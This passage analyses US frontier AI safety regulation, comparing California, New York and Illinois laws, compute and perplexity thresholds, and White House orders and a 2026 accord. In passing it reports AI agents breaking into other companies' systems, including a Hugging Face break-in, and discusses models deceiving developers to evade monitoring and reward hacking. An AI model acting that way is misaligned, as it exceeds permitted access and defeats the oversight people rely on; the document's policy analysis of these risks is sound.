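Northgate risked a penalty only because its promise was precise. A developer whose framework promised "appropriate safeguards" could have released the same model in March without amending its framework. Publish-and-follow therefore exposes only the company that promised more to a penalty, so a competent lawyer will advise clients to promise less.

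Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate compliance documents, which is some evidence that companies respond to this incentive. But most companies' policies were vague before any law gave them a reason to be, so it is hard to tell how much vagueness the laws have added.

Defenders of publish-and-follow reply that publication lets outsiders compare frameworks, criticize the weak ones and tighten the rules later. Outsiders have clearly been able to make comparisons. SaferAI's researchers could identify the best existing practice on each of their criteria only because the policies were public. A regulator could use those practices as a first draft of a minimum-content rule and point to at least one developer that had already committed to each.

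It is less clear that publishing frameworks leads companies to tighten them. Amodei believes good practices spread, partly through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few of these conversations those companies become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", so other companies matching it would not be enough.

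On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published years of closely guarded training measurements. Microsoft soon released a comparable figure, and Anthropic published its own on 4 December. This was a small test, but it shows that companies can follow a good example quickly, at least when they give up only some secrecy. Holding back a product is much more expensive, and publicity has not stopped some companies from weakening their commitments.

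The objection is right about the incentive. The reply is convincing only if someone can act on the comparisons, either a legislature willing to revisit the subject every year or two or an agency that can raise the minimum by rule. Otherwise, publish-and-follow would probably leave companies with much the same policies they had in 2025, written in more careful legal language.

### Compute, spending or ability as the trigger

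All four designs need a trigger, which decides whom the law covers. American laws and bills have mostly used training compute, the number of computing operations that go into training a model, with a threshold of 10^26.

That number was always a rough guess. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, traces its use in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Supporters wanted the bill to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research had shown that models above the line were especially dangerous. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1. Much of its ability came from reinforcement learning and from extra computing time spent on each answer, and time spent on answers does not count as training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the line but did better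 than many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a run that crashed and had to start again. They also imagine a company using a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then using that design to train a successor below the threshold. If two states answered such questions differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Companies would also have a reason to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

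By December 2026 the 10^26 threshold looked badly out of date. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Those models may still be covered, since a statute may count more than a single training run. But a law whose duties apply only to models above the threshold could miss some of the most capable models in the world.

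Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. (Ball joined the White House science office after writing the paper.) Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. They expect this group and its budgets to change far more slowly than its models do, and think generalist legislators will find the companies easier to keep track of.

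AI developers can be compared with banks. American law largely regulates drugs product by product, because a drug stays the same once it is on the market. It regulates many financial firms as whole firms, because a failure somewhere in a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Some of the dangers at an AI developer also have little to do with any single model. For example, a spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or hundreds of small models working together might do what none of them could do alone.

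A spending trigger also has a serious gap, because a company that copied a larger developer's methods might build a dangerous model for far less than $1 billion and not be covered by the law. The sample text also covers only work aimed at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase lawyers could argue about for years. The spending trigger still looks better than a threshold of 10^26 operations for now, while so few companies are at the frontier.

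Measured ability seems the most natural trigger because the law is about dangerous abilities, but it gives companies a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring a company under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful while the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. Abilities also tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

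That argument is about which companies a law should cover. Any law based on RSPs still needs ability thresholds to determine when a covered company must add a safeguard or stop. Those thresholds again give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, so the law should require every covered company to test its models or have outsiders test them. Whether a company's models must be tested would then depend on its spending, and the results would determine what else it has to do, although tests can miss dangerous abilities.

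### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits based on a different measurement, called perplexity. Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a text it has not seen before, a model assigns a probability, p, to each token that actually comes next. Over a text of N tokens, the average of the negative logarithms is the model's loss, or log-perplexity:

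log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Perplexity is the exponential of that number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and before reinforcement learning.

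Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, with figures measured on OpenAI's own computer code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 from GPT-3.5 to that model. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

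He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, noted that he had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

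Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the case more generally eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their argument that shared standards are needed to keep more cautious developers from losing out to competitors, which is also a good argument for a statute.

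Perplexity is attractive as a legal trigger because it reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. A limit based on perplexity could also apply before anyone knows which new abilities to test for. Even *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

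Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss at all. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, scored on an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
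| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If lawmakers had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's figure in 2023, it would not have stopped most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

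Kaplan also warns that companies would game the number once a limit depended on it. For instance, a developer could leave useful material out of pretraining and add it afterwards. A limit on pretraining alone would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong aims. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another of Anthropic's points, that developers could use time spent waiting at a limit to find better ways to train.

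Pachocki had already conceded some of this, including that perplexity misses the gains from written-out reasoning. He had also pointed out that text is never fully predictable, so loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. As models approach that floor, the same improvement in loss corresponds to a larger gain in intelligence. If a legislature spaced its loss limits evenly, each step would therefore allow a larger jump in intelligence than the one before.

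Companies' figures are also hard to compare. Microsoft could report a directly comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it had OpenAI's test text and divided text into tokens the same way. A law would need a common test text that no developer had trained on, presumably held by a government office, and a unit that does not depend on tokens, such as bits per byte, which Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested.

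Kaplan prefers a combination of measures: ability scores taken after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors stationed at the company, and a delay before the company uses a new model to build the next one. These would catch more, but someone would have to exercise more judgment in applying them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (September 2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down. OpenAI has a similar interest in any measure it proposes.

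Perplexity could still be useful in a statute as a warning sign. If a covered company trained a model with a loss below a stated figure, the law could require an outside review before the company went further, whatever its other tests had found. This threshold's failure to flag a model like o3 would matter less as long as mandatory capability tests could catch it.

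## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

All three laws require developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain dangerous incidents to the state. Much of their wording is identical. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's registration and reporting requirements take effect at the start of 2027, and its framework requirement takes effect a year later.

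California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under the entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's law is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which legislators rewrote after the governor signed it. Illinois's law is SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
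| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| What the framework must contain | A description of the company's approach to ten topics | A description "in detail" of how it handles the same ten | As in California |
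| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing it | Allowed; publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Internal use of models | Confidential risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Same, but the state office must agree to another schedule | Similar to California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
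| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for safety staff | None in the act | Yes, for safety staff |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
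| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### Which companies, models and dangers the laws cover

Only a "large frontier developer" needs a framework. This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell could therefore train a frontier model without writing a framework. A company that meets only the computing threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large frontier developers, so it is unclear what fine, if any, a smaller developer would face for ignoring these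 duties.

All three laws count the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. None mentions failed runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data, so it is unclear whether those count. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations each. If that figure includes the later stages of training, the laws do not require its framework to cover those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

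The definition of catastrophic risk is the same in substance everywhere. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
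- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list is narrower than the companies' own policies in at least two respects. It seems to exclude cyberattacks that human hackers direct closely with a model's help, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for cyber capabilities in general. It also omits automated AI research, which a company would have to address only where it could lead to one of the listed dangers, most obviously loss of control. No state therefore requires Anthropic to have the threshold for automated AI research that it says it has reached.

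The definition of catastrophic risk is also stricter than some company policies. It excludes information that is already publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude). A developer can therefore argue that its model poses no catastrophic risk because a textbook contains similar information, but not because a rival's chatbot provides it. The laws still let a company write a competitor clause into its framework, so this limit affects what counts as a risk more than what the company has to do about it.

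### What goes into a framework and how a company can change it

The framework must cover ten topics. The company has to describe how it uses national and international standards, sets and assesses capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, and reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It also has to describe how it uses outside assessors, updates the framework, secures unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, organizes its internal governance, and handles risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

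A developer's description of its practices can contain little detail. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" a developer assesses, mitigates and manages catastrophic risks. New York's phrase "describes in detail" should make a one-sentence answer harder to defend, and is probably the most useful difference between the two states' frameworks.

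The company must then "implement" and "comply with" the framework it has written, and each law lists failure to comply as a violation. This provision gives an RSP legal force. Until 2026, a developer that skipped a promised test risked bad publicity and perhaps a consumer-protection case. In California, the attorney general can now sue the developer.

The company may still rewrite the framework at any time. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. None of the three laws has a waiting period or lets an official reject a change, so the overnight rewrite by Northgate, the imaginary developer with late safeguards, would be legal in all three states. Northgate might try to release the model first and publish the change four weeks later. The attorney general could reply that the company must follow the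 published framework until it publishes another. I think that is the better reading, but the text is ambiguous.

Each law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models or how they are managing them. The ban isn't limited to the documents that the law requires, so it should also cover what a company writes about its voluntary RSP. Anthropic can put its stronger promises in a separate document, but it would risk breaking the law if it falsely claimed to be keeping them. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, which will protect most optimistic descriptions of safeguards that later fail.

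### Internal use, incidents and employees

Some of the worst outcomes could occur before a model goes on sale, a risk that all three laws address only lightly. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, but these summaries are exempt from public-records laws. The developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, so outsiders may never learn from these laws about a powerful model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

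The incident rules are weaker than the headline deadlines suggest, because the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow. It has four parts:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

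Even if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the best model in the world, the first part would not require the developer to report it until someone was injured. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, as far as is known, so it would probably count only under the fourth part, and only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself. California's bill was broader until late amendments limited several categories to events that cause harm.

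Developers must report a qualifying incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and within 15 days in California. The difference is considerable, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, but it also matters when the period begins. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same test and adds a second, the developer's own determination that one has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for a long internal investigation before the deadline starts to run.

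California and Illinois forbid developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on general whistleblower law, as would outside contractors who test models. California's legislators removed those contractors from the bill.

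California and Illinois both require an anonymous internal reporting channel, monthly updates to the person who used it, and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these as requirements that go beyond California's. If anything, California protects employees better. Its statute lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins. Once the employee shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the company must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The equivalent section in Illinois has neither provision, and New York's act has no whistleblower section.

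### What the Illinois audits will examine

Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state.

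The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that contains the framework duty. That section requires the company to follow its own framework, so the auditor must compare what the company promised with what it did. The report must also describe any material deviation and assess internal controls, including whether the company has given the senior staff in charge enough authority.

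Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes are "actually operating as intended". That is right, and it improves on taking the company's word for it. But a company can follow its process exactly and still release a dangerous model. If a developer set its bioweapons threshold absurdly high, tested a model honestly against it and released the model when it scored below it, the auditor could object in the recommendations but would have to find that the company had complied.

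The company also chooses the auditor. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois created no system for licensing auditors or overseeing their work. The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but nobody checks this in advance.

### Which parts of an RSP become binding

METR's five ingredients of a good RSP give a fairly exact measure of what the states have turned into law.

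- Limits: the company must explain how it defines and assesses its thresholds. It can put them at any level and need not attach a number.
- Protections: it must describe its safeguards and use the ones it has promised. No official or court decides whether they are good enough.
- Evaluation: it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, with the results, when it releases a new model. It picks the tests and the pass marks.
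- Response: it has no duty to pause training, delay a release or withdraw a model, unless it writes one into its framework.
- Accountability: it must publish the framework, justify changes, report incidents and tell the truth about risk. Illinois adds an auditor, and two of the three states protect some employees who speak up.

The laws are therefore strongest on accountability, which was among the weaker parts of many voluntary policies. They leave the other four parts to each company.

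SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026. If the company had put its promise to pause into the framework it wrote for California, it could still have dropped the promise, as long as it published the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic did roughly that for its RSP without any legal duty. California could have penalized Anthropic only if it had broken the promise while it was still in the published framework.

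New York and Illinois bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current statement of its ownership, addresses and contacts and paid its share of the program's costs. This is their only outright ban on any of these activities, and it applies regardless of how dangerous the model is. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The fee is important because it gives the offices that receive the reports a source of money that does not depend entirely on the state budget.

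New York's office could also strengthen the state's law over time, because it can issue rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as information after an incident. The text contains nothing about setting thresholds or judging safeguards, so a rule that did either would be easy to challenge.

### How stricter bills became these laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, *SB 1047*, by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill's central provision would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for almost anything except training and testing, if there was an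 "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable critical harm. A company could therefore have followed its own framework perfectly and still broken the law if the framework was inadequate.

The bill would also have required annual outside checks on compliance and created a state Board of Frontier Models that could update the law's scope. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model. If a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

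Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous (Newsom 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting, and that it was not based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He still agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", and accepted that California might have to act alone.

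In a California State Senate press release, Wiener criticized the governor's message, summarizing it as a complaint that the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. He also pointed out that the companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable".

Newsom then asked a group led by the academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes for a report on frontier AI policy. The report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Wiener built SB 53 around those ideas. The new bill had no ban on unreasonably risky releases, no shutdown requirement, no state board and no duties for computing providers.

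Amendments narrowed SB 53 again in the last weeks of the session. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes, made to address opponents' concerns, removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also made risk assessments for internal use confidential, and replaced the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered with a yearly recommendation to legislators. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

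SB 53 does little about the objection Newsom stressed most. It has the same 10^26 threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue test limits the main duties to large companies. Three business groups complained in 2025 that this ignored small developers of dangerous models, and they quoted the governor's own experts, who had advised against generic thresholds based on company size. SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in demanding less, and I read that as a better guide to what Newsom would sign than the reasons in his veto message.

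New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. An early version required third-party audits, but legislators dropped this requirement after what CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls fierce opposition. The version that the California committee compared with SB 53 had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and whistleblower protections for employees and contractors. The committee linked to an earlier print than the one the governor signed, so legislators may have removed the whistleblower section before their final vote in June 2025.

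Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would change it. The bill still barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Before that rule applied, the amending act repealed the whole article and replaced it with text taken largely from SB 53, in effect replacing a rule about the safety of models with one about frameworks. The act also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level and moved the start date from 90 days after enactment to 1 January 2027. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and gained the new office and its rulemaking power.

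Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, keeps California's structure but includes the audits that California and New York had dropped. The audit requirement starts two years earlier than California had planned.

### Achievement or disclosure

Supporters can fairly say that the realistic alternative was no law at all. SB 1047 failed, and CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had gained no traction while bills close to existing industry practice had passed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 53 was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states, and within ten months two of them had based laws on it. Companies cannot easily escape the rule by leaving one state, because three large states have nearly the same rule and New York's applies to any frontier model that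 operates there even in part.

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic made the stronger argument that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A shared duty to publish makes it harder to cut back, at least on disclosure. The California legislature had also found that not every developer was reporting consistently. Under the law, a company that has never taken RSPs seriously has to write a safety policy and follow it.

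The argument against these laws is that they have made companies describe their safety work without improving it. The Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe the California and New York laws as "transparency-centered", while recognizing that developers must follow what they publish. The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs a framework, and it is trivial for the leading developers.

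At the signing, Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, compared it to the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. But governments regulated air travel more strictly than the bill regulates AI. They set standards for aircraft and certified each design before it could carry passengers, rather than only asking manufacturers to publish and follow their own safety plans.

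I think the critics are right about the content of the frameworks but somewhat unfair about their legal effect. Requiring developers to "comply with" their frameworks creates a duty to act, so a developer that has made a specific promise can no longer quietly ignore it. But the laws don't stop it from making a vaguer promise next time.

Anthropic backed SB 53 partly because it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and formalized things that Anthropic and others already did. OpenAI now urges states to pass matching laws. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), published nine days after Pritzker signed the Illinois law, meaning that if enough states adopt the same rules, they create a national standard without Congress. He named three essential elements: a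 published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits.

Audits had been too controversial for California and New York a year earlier, so including them is a real concession. But he warned states against "policy creep" and against conducting highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts should handle. That would rule out most of what the three laws lack, including any state judgment on whether a model's safeguards are adequate. His list for the states also omits whistleblower protection, though he wants Congress to require it.

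Other states are still deciding which version to follow. When CSIS completed its comparison in June 2026, a Michigan bill would require third-party audits, as Illinois does, while a Massachusetts bill would leave them optional, as California does.

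## What the White House has done by order and by agreement

Presidents have set rules for the leading AI developers, or made agreements with them, much faster than legislatures have. In October 2023 Joe Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from these developers. In the summer of 2026 Donald Trump's officials took about two months to set up a voluntary review of new models, and that September six companies signed a safety accord at a single White House meeting. But only Biden's order put a legal duty on developers, and it lasted less than 15 months.

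### Biden's reporting requirement

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten national security or public safety. These companies had to keep the government informed about:

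- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on their models for dangers involving biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing events, or the model copying itself. A company that had not tested for one of these dangers apparently did not have to report on it.

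The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which is fast enough to reach the 10^26 threshold for models in about 11.6 days. The Commerce Department could change these figures as the technology changed.

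This covered a small part of an RSP's accountability element. Developers had to tell the government what they had found, but did not have to set capability thresholds, add safeguards or hold back any models.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for legal authority, on the grounds that the reports would help "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Presidents mostly use that statute to secure supplies for national defense, so a company could have argued in court that it did not cover safety tests on a commercial chatbot. Trump made the question moot by revoking the order on 20 January 2025, which required no vote, comment period or replacement. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now describes the order as "defunct".

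The 10^26 figure survives in three state laws. The Commerce Department also kept the AI Safety Institute, which it had announced the same week as Biden's order, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

### The June 2026 review of new models

Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025 and published a legislative framework for Congress in March 2026. By that spring his administration wanted to see powerful models before their release, mainly because of what they could do in cyberattacks. Trump was due to sign a broad order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

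The narrower order that he signed on 2 June is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a process that works roughly as follows:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". This label depends on measured ability, so it has nothing to do with the 10^26 line in state law.
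2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may together choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defenses.

Every step the developer takes in this process is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also does not specify what should happen if the government finds that a model is dangerous. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

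Companies and officials met at the White House on 4 August, three days after the deadline, and the companies agreed to the arrangement. The administration has kept the resulting framework private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described parts of it using reports and people familiar with the process. It apparently covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Several offices share the review. The framework appears to exclude models that anyone can download, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

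The framework may slightly restrict internal use, which state law mostly doesn't regulate. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's employees would have limited access. But officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, and by then a company may have been using the model internally for months. Internal use can be risky, since one of the models behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was unreleased.

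Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about how voluntary the order is. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it voluntary in form, but pointed out that it sets up a lasting system with classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated in private. Some developers of open models feared that customers would prefer products with apparent government approval. These pressures are real, and a company that sells to the government has good reason to cooperate, but they are much weaker than a licensing rule because a company that declines the review breaks no law. The secrecy is the more serious problem, because outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept an agreement they are not allowed to read.

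### The September accord, clause by clause

Trump and six executives signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* on 29 September 2026. Five of the executives represented AI developers: Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The sixth, Jensen Huang, heads the chipmaker Nvidia. On the same day Trump ordered federal departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's title refers to AI in general, not only to systems more capable than people.

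The accord is one page long and contains four commitments without dates. CNA (2026) reported that the companies agreed on dates with the White House on 3 December.

| Commitment | What each company agreed to do | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
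| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the whole system | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The fullest version of the text is in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, and its exact wording matters.

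The first commitment is to "robust internal controls" that monitor models "during training and deployment around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". Covering training goes further than the state laws, which require a public report only when a company makes a model available to others. But the commitment is to monitor, and a company can monitor a dangerous ability without doing anything to contain it. The only outcome the companies promised is that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Agents from several of these companies had broken into other firms' systems in the preceding months.

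The second commitment requires an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems. This is ordinary internal audit, which SaferAI found missing from most companies' policies in 2025.

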